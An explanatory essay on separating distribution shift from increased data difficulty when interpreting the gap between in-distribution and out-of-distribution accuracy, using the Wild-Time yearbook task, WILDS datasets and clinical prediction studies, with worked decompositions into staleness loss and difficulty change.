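# Telling distribution shift from harder data by comparing in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

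## The comparison and the terms it uses

A machine-learning model learns from examples collected up to some date, and often makes more mistakes on examples that arrive later. Researchers measure this drop in accuracy by comparing the model's accuracy on examples from the training period that they kept out of training with its accuracy on examples from later years. The usual explanation for a difference is distribution shift, meaning that the data have changed since the model was trained. Another possibility is that the later examples are harder for any model someone might train.

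Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a small neural network to tell from an American high-school yearbook portrait whether the student was male or female. The task is part of *Wild-Time*, a collection of tests for how well models keep their accuracy over time. The network learned from portraits taken before 1970. It was right on 97.99% of other portraits from those years and 79.50% of portraits from after 1970, a drop of more than 18 points. Always answering "female" would be right about half the time, so the network still did far better than guessing on the later portraits.

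For *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) gathered 949 scanned yearbooks and kept the 37,921 senior portraits from 1905 to 2013 in which the student faced the camera. Smiles grew wider over the century, and glasses and hair followed fashion, from the finger waves of the 1930s to the Afros and long hair of the 1970s. The students changed too. Fewer than one in ten American 18-year-olds finished high school in the early 1900s, and almost half did by the end of the 1960s.

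A classifier labelled the portraits male or female by appearance, and crowd workers settled the difficult cases. If appearance became a poorer guide in some decade, the labels from that decade probably contain more errors, which would lower the measured accuracy of even a perfect model. Yao and colleagues also shrank every portrait to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels, which leaves little other detail to judge by when the hair is ambiguous.

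The network may have learned cues that went out of date, or the later portraits may be harder to sort, even for a network trained on many of them. Both could be true.

### Splitting by date

A model can score well on its own training examples by memorising them, so researchers test it on held-out examples, which they set aside before training. They usually shuffle the whole collection and set aside a random part. Training and held-out examples then come from the same mixture of years, and the held-out score estimates how the model would do on more data of the same kind. With the yearbooks, this means the network trains on some portraits from 1985 and is tested on others from the same year. This is a poor test for real use, where a team builds a model today and runs it on next year's data.

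A date split copies the real situation because the researcher trains only on data from before a chosen date and tests on data from after it. Yao and colleagues combined the two methods by cutting the yearbooks at 1970 and then setting aside a random 10% of the portraits from each earlier year. (Their main text puts the training data "before 1970", while their appendix counts 1970 as the last training year.) This left about 14,900 portraits for training, about 1,700 held-out portraits from the same years, and about 21,400 later ones.

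In-distribution (ID) accuracy is a model's accuracy on held-out examples from its training period, here 97.99%. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same model's accuracy on examples from later periods, here 79.50%. The ID-OOD gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, here 18.49 percentage points.

Each score is an average over years. If R_t is the accuracy on portraits from year t, and there are n later years, then

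OOD accuracy = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

and every year counts equally, however few portraits it has. A single OOD figure can therefore cover good years and bad ones. Each score is also an average over three training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The standard deviation across runs was 1.40 points for the ID score and 6.23 for the OOD score. In other words, how well the network coped with later portraits depended a good deal on luck in training, while its score on its own period hardly did. The gap is about three times the larger of those two figures, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation for it.

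"Out-of-distribution" is a slightly misleading name here, because the researcher applies it to later examples whether or not they differ from the earlier ones. Yao and colleagues' definitions allow two neighbouring years to have identical distributions.

### Three ways the data can change

A distribution, in this setting, is a list of how often each combination of input and label turns up. Write x for the input (a portrait), y for the label (male or female), and P(x, y) for the distribution. Distribution shift is any difference in P(x, y) between the data a model trained on and the data someone tests it on. When the two sets of data come from different periods, the name is temporal shift. There are two ways to break P(x, y) into parts:

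P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of each input given the label. The common forms of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), how often different inputs occur, while P(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

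Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, P(y), while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(x | y), stays the same. In the example from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), someone trains a pneumonia predictor in August and an outbreak follows. Pneumonia causes the same symptoms as before, but far more people have it.

Conditional shift, which many papers call concept drift or concept shift, is a change in P(y | x), the relation between input and label, so that the same input now has a different label. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of diagnostic criteria for mental illness. Psychiatrists have revised these criteria over the years, so the same patient might receive a different diagnosis in a different decade.

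These forms overlap more than their definitions suggest. In the outbreak example, suppose 1% of patients have pneumonia in August and 20% have it during the outbreak, and that 80% of people with pneumonia cough, against 10% of everyone else. Of 1,000 patients in August, 8 cough because of pneumonia and 99 for other reasons, so about 7% of those who cough have pneumonia. During the outbreak, 160 of 1,000 cough because of pneumonia and 80 for other reasons, so two-thirds of those who cough have it. Only the frequency of the disease has changed, but this also changes the probability of pneumonia given a cough, which is what a model that predicts diagnosis from symptoms has to estimate. This is why some analyses drop label shift as a separate category and use only two, changes in P(x) and changes in P(y | x).

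Researchers don't quite agree on which kind of shift the yearbook data show. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, describe it as mainly a change in P(x), whereas Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, think the data fit a mixture of covariate and conditional shift. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as the input. If the input is the full face, the right label for any particular face is presumably the same in 1950 and in 1980, and only the mix of faces has changed. But suppose the network relies mostly on hair length. If long hair nearly always meant a girl in 1950 and quite often meant a boy in 1975, the relation between the cue and the label has changed, which is conditional shift.

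None of the three forms is the same thing as "harder". The vision system loses accuracy at night because its training data had no dark images, and training on dark images would repair that loss. It may also lose accuracy because dark images contain less information, in which case even a system trained entirely at night would do worse. Both losses come from the same covariate shift. So if "distribution shift" means any difference between the two periods, harder data are a kind of distribution shift, and blaming the drop on shift becomes almost automatic. People usually want to know only how much accuracy the model lost because it was trained on data from the wrong period.

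### The usual inference

In its simplest form the argument runs as follows. The network scored 97.99% on held-out portraits from its own period, so it had learned to sort such portraits. Its training data were therefore not too hard to learn from. It then did much worse on later portraits, and the drop must come from the shift between the periods. Yao and colleagues put this in a sentence, attributing the drop to distribution shift "rather than the difficulty of training timestamps", where a timestamp is, for the yearbooks, a year. (They did not rest their case on this alone. They also trained models on data from both periods.)

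The argument works well against one worry, that the network never learned the task properly. If the network had scored 80% on the held-out portraits from before 1970, that worry would be reasonable, and 79.50% on later portraits would need no special explanation. The high ID score removes the worry. But the sentence mentions only the difficulty of the *training* years, and a good score on portraits from the 1950s doesn't show how hard the portraits from the 1990s are.

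Iovine and colleagues argue that researchers widely read the gap as a failure to adapt, when the later examples may just be noisier or the classes less distinct. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) gave a similar warning before Wild-Time in *WILDS*, an earlier set of tests for models under distribution shift. They describe scoring a model on held-out data from its own training distribution as common practice, and caution that a gap measured this way can also reflect how hard each set of data is to fit. Pang Wei Koh and Chelsea Finn worked on both WILDS and Wild-Time.

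Their example is a program that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are harder to pick out. If the program is trained in one region and tested in a denser one, its accuracy will probably drop. Some of that drop would remain even if the program had been trained only on photographs from the denser region.

### Why the cause matters

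The two explanations have different remedies. If the model is out of date, retraining it on recent data can be very effective. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier for questions on the Stack Exchange forums got steadily worse over a year without retraining, while a version retrained every quarter recovered sharply each time.

If the later cases are harder for every model, a retrained model will also do worse on them. The fraud detectors in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) may be a mild example. The retrained versions did better than the one that wasn't retrained, but their scores kept falling too. It is hard to be sure why, because a retrained model immediately starts to go out of date again, and fraud became rarer over the same period, which by itself tends to lower the kind of scores the study used.

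A wrong diagnosis can waste money on unnecessary retraining. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) note that retraining takes computing, energy, experts' time to deploy and maintain the model, and work to collect and clean new data, and that putting any new model into service adds risk. They also point out that CARA, an existing method for deciding when to retrain, assumes that the difficulty of the task stays constant, which is the assumption in question here.

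Many teams retrain their models without first diagnosing what is wrong. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), most of them retrain every night, when a dashboard alarm goes off, or when somebody notices a problem. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, find that researchers, too, mostly assume the response to drift is to update the model. They describe how this can do harm when an upstream fault corrupts the incoming data and looks like drift, because a model retrained on that data learns the corruption. It is then better to go back to the previous version and fix the fault.

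Even when the cause is a change between periods, retraining on the latest data is only one option. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) write in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* that "different distribution shifts require different solutions". If familiar inputs have only become more or less common, reweighting the old training data to match the new mix may be enough. If new kinds of input have appeared, someone has to collect and label examples of them. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the old data may be of little use. If the inputs no longer contain enough information to predict the label, the team needs better inputs, which for the yearbook network might mean portraits larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

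Hospitals face the same choice with more at stake. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) describes an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. In April 2020 the pandemic changed the mix of patients, the alarm began to go off without cause, and the hospital switched it off. Ji and colleagues wanted a definition of temporal shift that hospitals could use to tell when a model needs updating. They chose to compare the old model with a newly trained one on the same current patients, and deliberately left out the old model's past score.

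## What the accuracy gap can and cannot show

Difficulty could explain a low score on later data in two easily confused ways. The training period may have been hard, so the model never learned the task well, or the later period may be harder for any model, including one trained on it. The yearbook network's high ID score is evidence against the first explanation but not for or against the second.

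A high ID score also doesn't show whether the model has learned a pattern that holds outside its training data. *WOODS* (2022), a collection of tests on time series, includes an artificial example in which each signal combines a low frequency and a high one. The label matches the high frequency 75% of the time in every set of signals. It matches the low frequency 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A model does best on the two training sets by following the low frequency, which makes it right about 85% of the time on similar signals but only about 10% of the time on the test set.

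Holzinger and Colletti found a milder version of this in real data. The models that relied on small, highly informative details were the most accurate in their own period but lost accuracy fastest, because those details were often the ones that changed.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Iovine and colleagues write accuracy as a function of two periods, which makes the missing information easy to see. Let A(s,t) be the accuracy of a model trained on data from period s and tested on held-out data from period t. If s is the earlier period and t the later one, ID accuracy is A(s,s) and OOD accuracy is A(s,t).

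There is also A(t,t), the accuracy in the later period of a model trained on that same period. A model of this kind is a reference model (some papers call it an oracle), and researchers use it to estimate what accuracy was attainable. Subtracting A(t,t) from the gap and adding it back gives

A(s,s) − A(s,t) = [A(s,s) − A(t,t)] + [A(t,t) − A(s,t)]

The first bracket is the difficulty change, which is how much lower attainable accuracy is in the later period. The second is the staleness loss, which is how much accuracy the model loses on the later period because it trained on the earlier one.

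This is arithmetic, so it holds whatever the three accuracies are. But the usual comparison measures only A(s,s) and A(s,t), not A(t,t). If A(t,t) were one point higher, the difficulty change would be one point smaller and the staleness loss one point larger, and the gap would be the same. Measuring the two observed scores more carefully therefore can't determine how the gap divides.

The two scores do limit how large each effect can be. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and a model trained on the right period normally does at least as well as one trained on the wrong period, so A(t,t) for the yearbooks should lie between 79.50% and 100%. The staleness loss would then be between 0 and 20.50 points, and the difficulty change between −2.01 and 18.49 points, where a negative number means that the later portraits are easier. Staleness could therefore account for all of the drop or none of it.

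The assumption that the right period is the better one to train on is reasonable but not certain. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* compared medical risk models across a series of populations, using the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who doesn't. No model imported from another population beat the one built in the test population. In one population, the local model had an AUC of 0.663 and the worst imported model had an AUC of 0.556. But the local models had an advantage because they were tested on the data they were built from. An old model with plenty of training data can beat a new one with little. Iovine and colleagues allow for this by counting any case where the older model beats the reference as a tie.

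The staleness loss is closely related to what learning theory calls regret or excess risk, which is a model's average error on a distribution minus the lowest error that any model of the same class could reach on it. Agarwal and Zhang (2022) argue in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* that regret is easier to compare between distributions than raw error, because subtracting the minimum removes the noise.

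Their example has two situations. In one, the number to predict is always 0.1. In the other, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a coin toss. The only permitted guesses are 0.3 and 0.6, and the error is the squared distance from the true number. In the first situation, 0.3 is the better guess, with an error of 0.04. Guessing 0.3 in the second situation raises the average error to 0.29. Switching to 0.6, the better guess there, would lower it only to 0.26. So 0.03 of the 0.25 increase comes from using the worse guess, and the other 0.22 comes from the second situation being harder, because no single number predicts a coin toss well.

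### Cases with the same gap and different causes

The invented cases below show how little the gap reveals by itself. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Case | A(s,s) | A(s,t) | A(t,t) | ID-OOD gap | Difficulty change | Staleness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of date | 90 | 75 | 89 | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| Harder data | 90 | 75 | 76 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Hard throughout | 60 | 59 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
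| Hidden staleness | 90 | 90 | 97 | 0 | −7 | 7 |

A team that measures only ID and OOD accuracy can't tell the first two cases apart. Training on current data would gain 14 points in one and a single point in the other. (The second team may still have to stop using its model, if 75% is too low for the job.)

When the task is hard throughout, the model does poorly in both periods and the gap is close to zero. A hard training period can explain low accuracy in the later period, but it gives no reason to expect a large drop from the earlier period.

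Hidden staleness is the easiest case to miss. The later data are easier, so a model trained on recent data would reach 97%, while the old model stays at 90%. Anyone tracking only the old model's accuracy would see no change and conclude that nothing was wrong.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they apply a model to a new group of patients. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, used patients from one drug trial to build a model that predicts death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. Its inputs were age, a movement score, and whether the pupils reacted to light. They tested the model on 14 other groups of patients and also refitted it in each group to get a reference. Their measure was the c-statistic, which for this kind of model equals the AUC.

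The model scored 0.71 in the trial it came from. In the SLIN study it scored 0.68, and so did a version refitted to the SLIN patients, so the whole drop came from harder data. The SLIN patients were more alike than those in the original trial, which makes it harder to rank them by risk. In another study, HIT I, the original model scored 0.72, slightly above its original score, but the refitted version scored 0.79. The original model therefore lost 0.07 to staleness even though its score had not dropped. These studies cover different groups of patients, not later periods, and the refitted models have a small advantage because they were scored on the same patients used to fit them.

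Nieboer and colleagues checked a statistical test that uses the c-statistic to assess whether a model will carry over to new patients. Its proposers took a significant result as a sign that the model may need revising. The result was significant for SLIN, where refitting did not improve the model, but not for HIT I, where refitting improved it a lot. It was not significant in ten of the 14 groups, and Nieboer and colleagues found that wrong coefficients were doing substantial harm in eight of those ten.

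The yearbooks offer a rough example across time. Around 1970, one system that Iovine and colleagues tested was about 99% accurate in its own period and about 77% accurate in the following years, and it kept about 90% of the accuracy of a reference model. Dividing 77 by 0.9 puts the reference at roughly 86%. The gap of 22 points then splits into about 13 points of difficulty and 9 of staleness. The paper attributes the drop largely to harder data. That seems fair as far as it goes, but 9 points is still a lot to lose by training on the wrong years. (The system and the training procedure were different from those behind the 97.99% and 79.50%, so this split doesn't carry over to that gap.)

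### What has to hold for the gap to measure staleness

If the whole gap is staleness, then A(t,t) equals A(s,s), meaning attainable accuracy was the same in both periods. Sometimes there is good reason to believe this. In Koh and colleagues' collection, one dataset contains photographs from 323 wildlife cameras and another contains code from 8,421 repositories. The cameras and repositories were split at random between the training and test sets, so neither set should be much harder, and Koh and colleagues accept the ordinary gap for these two datasets.

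A split by date does not assign years to the training and test sets at random, so anything that made portraits harder to sort after 1970 affects only the test set.

The held-out data must also be unseen, because test items that have leaked into the training data make ID accuracy too high and the gap too large. The way a model's settings are chosen can also bias the comparison. Yao and colleagues chose settings by performance on data from the training years, which slightly favours the ID score. Koh and colleagues used data that resembled the shifted test set, and they note that this makes their gaps slightly too small.

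The held-out portraits are a random tenth of each early year, so many of them probably come from the same yearbooks as the training portraits, with the same photographer and lighting. The later portraits all come from yearbooks that are not in the training set. Some of the accuracy gap may therefore be due to unfamiliar yearbooks rather than the passage of time, and that part would appear even if the network were tested on a new school from 1960.

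The scoring rule also has to stay the same. If the labelers change their standards, or if one score weights every year equally and the other weights every example equally, the two scores measure different things.

Finally, both scores need to come from enough data and enough training runs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which built a new test set for a collection of labelled photographs, reports that with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is at most about one point either way. With 400 images, it can be about five points either way, so accuracy on a single year of portraits may be too imprecise to be useful.

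Random variation between training runs is a separate source of error, and a larger test set doesn't reduce it. The yearbook network's OOD accuracy varied so much that a single run could easily have produced a gap of 12 points or one of 25.

### How class balance moves accuracy

Accuracy can fall a long way even when a model treats every kind of case exactly as it did before. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of positive cases (its sensitivity) and 60% of negative ones (its specificity). If p is the share of cases that are positive, then

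accuracy = 0.90 × p + 0.60 × (1 − p)

If a model correctly classifies 90% of positive cases and 60% of negative cases, its accuracy depends on how common each class is. When 80% of cases are positive, accuracy is 72% + 12% = 84%. When only 30% are positive, it is 27% + 42% = 69%. Label shift alone causes this 15-point drop, because negative cases, which the model was always worse at, have become more common.

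The loss may be avoidable. Calling every case negative would now be right 70% of the time, which beats the model. Suppose a stricter threshold for calling a case positive would reverse the two rates, giving a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Accuracy in the later period would then be 18% + 63% = 81%. If 81% is the best achievable accuracy, staleness accounts for 12 of the 15 points lost and difficulty for 3, and moving the threshold would recover the 12.

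Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would show that neither had changed. The AUC also stays the same when only the class balance changes. Yao and colleagues use it instead of accuracy to evaluate predictions of hospital deaths, where the two outcomes are far from balanced. The AUC still depends on how alike the patients are, as the SLIN result shows. Class balance is unlikely to explain much of the drop in the yearbooks, since Holzinger and Colletti describe the two labels as approximately balanced over time.

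### The objection that harder data are a shift

Harder data are usually a distribution shift themselves, so the two are usually not separate explanations for a drop in accuracy.

Suppose the yearbooks contain clear portraits, which the best possible network sorts correctly 98% of the time, and ambiguous ones, which it sorts correctly 70% of the time. If the ambiguous share rises from 10% to 50%, that network's accuracy falls from 95.2% to 84%. This is covariate shift, because the mix of inputs has changed. The data has also become harder, because even that network loses 11.2 points, and training it on new portraits would not recover any of them.

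Label noise also lowers measured accuracy in a way that retraining can't fix. If clerks start to mislabel one portrait in ten at random, a network that gets the true answer 98% of the time will agree with the recorded label only 88.4% of the time. This is conditional shift, because the relation between input and label has changed. That relation also changed in the *WOODS* example, but in a way that a new model could learn.

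*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes a case where harder data and distribution shift overlap in the same way. It first suggests that a large drop in accuracy might occur because the new test set contains, by chance, more of the harder kinds of image, which would be sampling error. A footnote adds that the way the images were collected could have systematically favoured harder kinds, in which case the same images would count as a distribution shift.

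Even a large shift can leave both parts of the gap at zero. Nieboer and colleagues simulated patients whose risk depended on a single measurement. In the second group, the measurement varied more between patients, which makes them easier to rank, but its effect on risk was weaker, which makes them harder to rank. The two changes cancelled, so the c-statistic was 0.92 in both groups. Refitting did not change it.

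Distribution shift and harder data can both be present, so the useful question is how much of the lost accuracy would come back if someone trained a model on current data. The staleness loss is the part that would come back, and the difficulty change is the rest.

In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) formally define drift relative to a given training method. A stream of data has drifted if a model trained on the newer window reliably does better on that window than one trained on the older window. They contrast this definition with the common practice of monitoring a model's error on incoming data and retraining when the error changes. Either a fixed model's error or the best possible model can change without the other changing. To infer one change from the other, they need to assume, among other things, that the lowest attainable error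 is constant.

Some researchers test directly whether training on data from the test period recovers performance, without using the earlier score. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance (2026)* compares the answers of a language model trained on earlier prompts with those of a reference model trained on prompts from the test period, using another language model as the judge. Both models answer the same prompts, so harder prompts affect both. The model trained on earlier prompts lost more often as the time between training and testing increased.

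The opposite mistake is to measure difficulty by the old model's own errors. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift (2023)* defines a dataset's difficulty as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones. By that measure, the later yearbook portraits are more than twelve times as difficult as the earlier ones. The definition suits the paper's purpose of correcting a model's confidence, but here it would count every drop in accuracy as an increase in difficulty. The paper notes that difficulty depends on the classifier.

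### Attainable by which model, and from what data?

Attainable accuracy depends on the model as well as the data. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness (2024)* gives two reasons why a distribution may be hard to learn. The labels may be noisy, or the chosen kind of model may not fit the true relation between input and label. A better choice of model would fix only the second problem.

The amount of staleness also depends on the kind of model. Suppose y always equals x squared, and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first period and between 1 and 2 in the second. The best straight line has a slope of 1 in the first period and 3 in the second. Each line fits its own period equally well, but no single line fits both periods that well. For a straight-line model, the entire loss of accuracy is therefore staleness, even though the relation between x and y never changed.

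A decision tree can fit the curve across both ranges. It would still need examples from the second range, but it could learn them without losing accuracy on the first. Hinder and colleagues prove more generally that when only the inputs change, there may be no single linear regression that works well in both periods, but there will be a decision tree that does.

The choice of inputs matters at least as much. Paredes Cotoré and Fernández López (2026), in *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer*, tested a published model that predicts whether treatment before surgery will destroy a tumour completely. Its c-statistic was 0.78 in the original report but 0.62 in their Spanish hospital. Refitting the same six predictors to local patients recovered essentially none of the loss, giving 0.63, or 0.60 after correcting for testing the model on the patients used to fit it.

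They conclude that the predictors carry too little information, and note that reported scores for scan-based models are often above 0.8. If scans would help here too, the same patients are hard to predict from routine records but easier to predict from images. Only 73 of the 348 patients gave complete responses, so all of these figures are uncertain.

They seem wrong to rule out a different mix of patients as the main cause of the drop on the grounds that refitting would then have raised the score. Refitting corrects the coefficients but doesn't change the mix of patients. In SLIN the patients were more alike, the score fell, and refitting didn't raise it. The Spanish analysis also left out patients who avoided surgery after their tumours seemed to disappear. These were some of the clearest successes, so leaving them out could have made the remaining patients harder to tell apart.

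A difference in the amount of training data can mislead in a similar way. If the old model learned from 50,000 examples and the reference from 500 recent ones, the reference may do badly only because it had too little data. A(t,t) will then be too low, and errors the old model makes because it is out of date will seem to come from harder data. Koh and colleagues say that a fair reference trained only on the test distribution would need about as many examples as the original model had, and they couldn't meet that condition for any of their datasets.

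The staleness loss also depends on whether the reference has to work only on the later data. In the *WOODS* example, a model trained on all three sets of signals learns to follow the high frequency, and it reached about 74% on the set where the original model had managed 10%. Against that reference, the original model's staleness loss is about 64 points. A model trained on that set alone could be right 90% of the time by predicting the opposite of the low frequency, which would make the loss 80 points. *WOODS* uses the first reference because its aim is a single model that works everywhere. A team that only needs to handle current data would want the second.

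## Retraining on later data while keeping the test set fixed

Koh and colleagues argue for evaluating two models on the same test set, rather than one model on two test sets as is usual. One model is trained only on the original data, and the other is also trained on data like the test data. If the test examples are hard for any model, both scores fall, and the difference between them comes from the training. The second model's accuracy is therefore an estimate of A(t,t), which is missing from the yearbook comparison.

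Koh and colleagues' collection of wheat photographs holds 6,515 photographs from 12 countries, with 275,187 wheat heads in all. They trained a detector on photographs from Europe. They scored each photograph by dividing the number of heads the detector found by the total of heads found, heads missed and false alarms. The detector averaged 77.1% on other European photographs and 51.2% on photographs from North America and Australia, a gap of 25.9 points.

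They then moved a random half of the overseas photographs into the training set, took out the same number of European ones, and trained a new detector. On the remaining overseas photographs, the new detector scored 63.3% and the original one 49.6%. Training partly on photographs from the same regions therefore recovers 13.7 points. The new detector is still 13.8 points below the original's score in Europe, and most of that gap is probably because wheat is harder to detect in the overseas photographs.

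The causes differ a lot between sites. In one Kansas field, the original detector scored 48.9% and the new one 73.3%, so the wheat there was easy enough for a detector that had seen similar photographs. At a site in Arizona, retraining more than doubled the score, from 16.0% to 34.7%, but it was still very low. Koh and colleagues attribute the low score to harsh contrast and to heads hidden under leaves. In Saskatchewan, the scores were 77.1% and 78.3%, so the original detector had lost very little accuracy to distribution shift.

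### Five scores to compare with

Koh and colleagues use "in-distribution" for whichever score they compare with OOD accuracy, even if that score comes from the test distribution. They describe five ways to get this score. In the table, "original" data means data like the original model's training set, and "new" data means data like the OOD test set.

| Setting | Train on | Test on | Same test data as the OOD score? | Main cost |
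|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | New | New | Yes | A full-sized training set of new, labelled examples |
| Mixed-to-test | Original and new | New | Yes | Some new, labelled examples and another training run |
| Train-to-train | Original | Original | No | Almost nothing, because the original model serves for both scores |
| Average | All groups | All groups, averaged | No | Almost nothing |
| Random split | Original and new, shuffled | Original and new, shuffled | No | Another training run |

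Test-to-test measures A(t,t) directly, but none of the ten WILDS datasets had enough new data for it, so mixed-to-test is the practical substitute. The new examples normally replace some of the original ones so that both models train on the same number of examples. Yao and colleagues ran a check of this kind on the Wild-Time datasets, including the yearbooks.

Train-to-train is the ordinary comparison, which Koh and colleagues accept for the randomly split cameras and code repositories.

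When data contain distinct groups of people or places, the average setting compares a model's average accuracy with its accuracy on a group where it does badly. That group's data may be harder, and if the group is small, its measured accuracy also depends partly on chance. In a dataset of Amazon reviews, a model predicts the star rating from the text, and each reviewer contributes 75 test reviews. Average accuracy is 71.9%, while accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile is 53.8%. If the model were equally good for every reviewer, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%, so chance accounts for about 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap. Koh and colleagues add that some reviewers may write text that gives little clue to their rating.

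A random split puts both old and new data into the test set. If the new data are harder, the comparison score only partly reflects this, so some of the gap is still due to difficulty.

The published gaps below are sorted by setting. Scores are percentages, except for village wealth, where they are correlations between predicted and actual wealth.

| Task | Score reported | Setting | Comparison score | OOD score | Gap |
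|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads, new regions | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Land use from satellites, later years | Accuracy in the worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Genetic treatments of cells, new batches | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Village wealth from satellites, new countries | Correlation, urban or rural, whichever is worse | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
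| Animals on wildlife cameras, new cameras | Macro F1, a score averaged over species | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Code completion, new repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| Toxic comments | Accuracy on the worst group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
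| Amazon star ratings | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Activity of molecules, new structures | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |

Only four of the ten gaps come from a comparison that keeps the test data fixed, and the largest gap, for toxic comments, isn't one of them.

### How far the choice moves the gap

For five of the datasets, Koh and colleagues report both the ordinary gap and the gap against a model with mixed training.

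| Task | Ordinary gap | Gap against mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | 25.9 | 13.7 |
| Tumours | 22.9 | 11.9 |
| Land use, worst region | 26.0 | 16.3 |
| Land use, all images | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Genetic treatments | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Village wealth | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The land-use data most resemble the yearbooks because the split is by date. The original model was trained on satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013 and scored 59.7% on other images from those years. On images from 2016 onwards it scored 53.0%. A model that took half its training images from after 2013 scored 57.4% on the same later images. Of the 6.7 points the original model lost, 4.4 are therefore due to outdated training data and 2.3 to the later images being harder. For 2017, the last year in the data, the drop is 11.6 points, with 6.2 due to outdated training data and 5.4 to harder images.

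The table's 26.0-point drop in worst-region accuracy compares Europe on the early images with Africa on the later ones. On the early images, Europe is the worst region, at about 58%, and Africa is one of the best, at 69.1%. On the later images, Africa is by far the worst, at 32.3%, so its own accuracy fell by 36.8 points. After mixed training, the worst region scored 48.6%, so Africa scored at least that. Mixed training therefore recovered at least 16.3 of Africa's 36.8 points, and the remainder, at most 20.5 points, could be due to harder images.

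The gap can also grow when the test set stays fixed. In the cell data, a model predicts from microscope images which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. It scored 35.9% on images from the batches of experiments it was trained on and 29.9% on new batches, a gap of 6.0 points. A model trained on both kinds of batches scored 39.8% on the new ones, which widens the gap to 9.9 points. Koh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the new batches containing relatively few cells of a type that the models classify less accurately. The new batches are therefore easier overall, so the ordinary gap understated the loss.

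Yelp reviews showed a similar pattern across years. A language model trained on a million reviews from 2006 to 2013 was 71.4% accurate on reviews from those years and 76.0% accurate on reviews from 2014 to 2019. But a model trained on the later years did better still, by about 3 points on reviews from 2018. On Amazon reviews split by date, the model trained on earlier reviews also scored slightly higher on later years, and it trailed the model trained on later reviews by at most 1.1 points.

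The mixed-training results support the claim that difficulty doesn't explain the whole drop in any of the five datasets. Koh and colleagues go further and conclude that harder test data are not the reason for the drops. That is too strong for the wheat dataset, where difficulty seems to account for about half of the drop.

### A case where retraining recovered nothing

Koh and colleagues also examined records of New York's "stop-and-frisk" policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They oppose the policy as racially discriminatory and used the records only to study how models fail. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon really had one. They trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on stops from 2009 and 2010, using 29 details an officer could note beforehand, such as whether a radio call had prompted the stop. They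 tested it on 289,863 stops from 2011 and 2012.

They set the model's threshold so that it caught 60% of weapons, then measured precision, the share of flagged people who had a weapon. Precision was 36.2% for white pedestrians, 18.3% for Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% for Black pedestrians. If the low figure for Black pedestrians came from training on the wrong mix of people, a model trained only on Black pedestrians should do better. With the same number of training examples, that model reached 13.1%. The Bronx had the lowest precision of the five boroughs, at 7.5%, and a model trained only on stops there reached 7.4%.

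The disparities therefore don't come from a mismatch between training and test groups. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and that a better model might need information that isn't on the form.

Part of the explanation may be simpler. Black people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon were one-fifth as likely to have one as white people stopped for the same reason, and a model's precision falls when fewer of the people stopped are armed. Suppose a model flags 60% of people with a weapon and 10% of people without one, whatever their race. If 10% of the people stopped in one group are armed, 40% of those flagged will be armed. If only 2% are armed in another group, about 11% of those flagged will be. Retraining can't fix this difference either, though it isn't noise in the usual sense.

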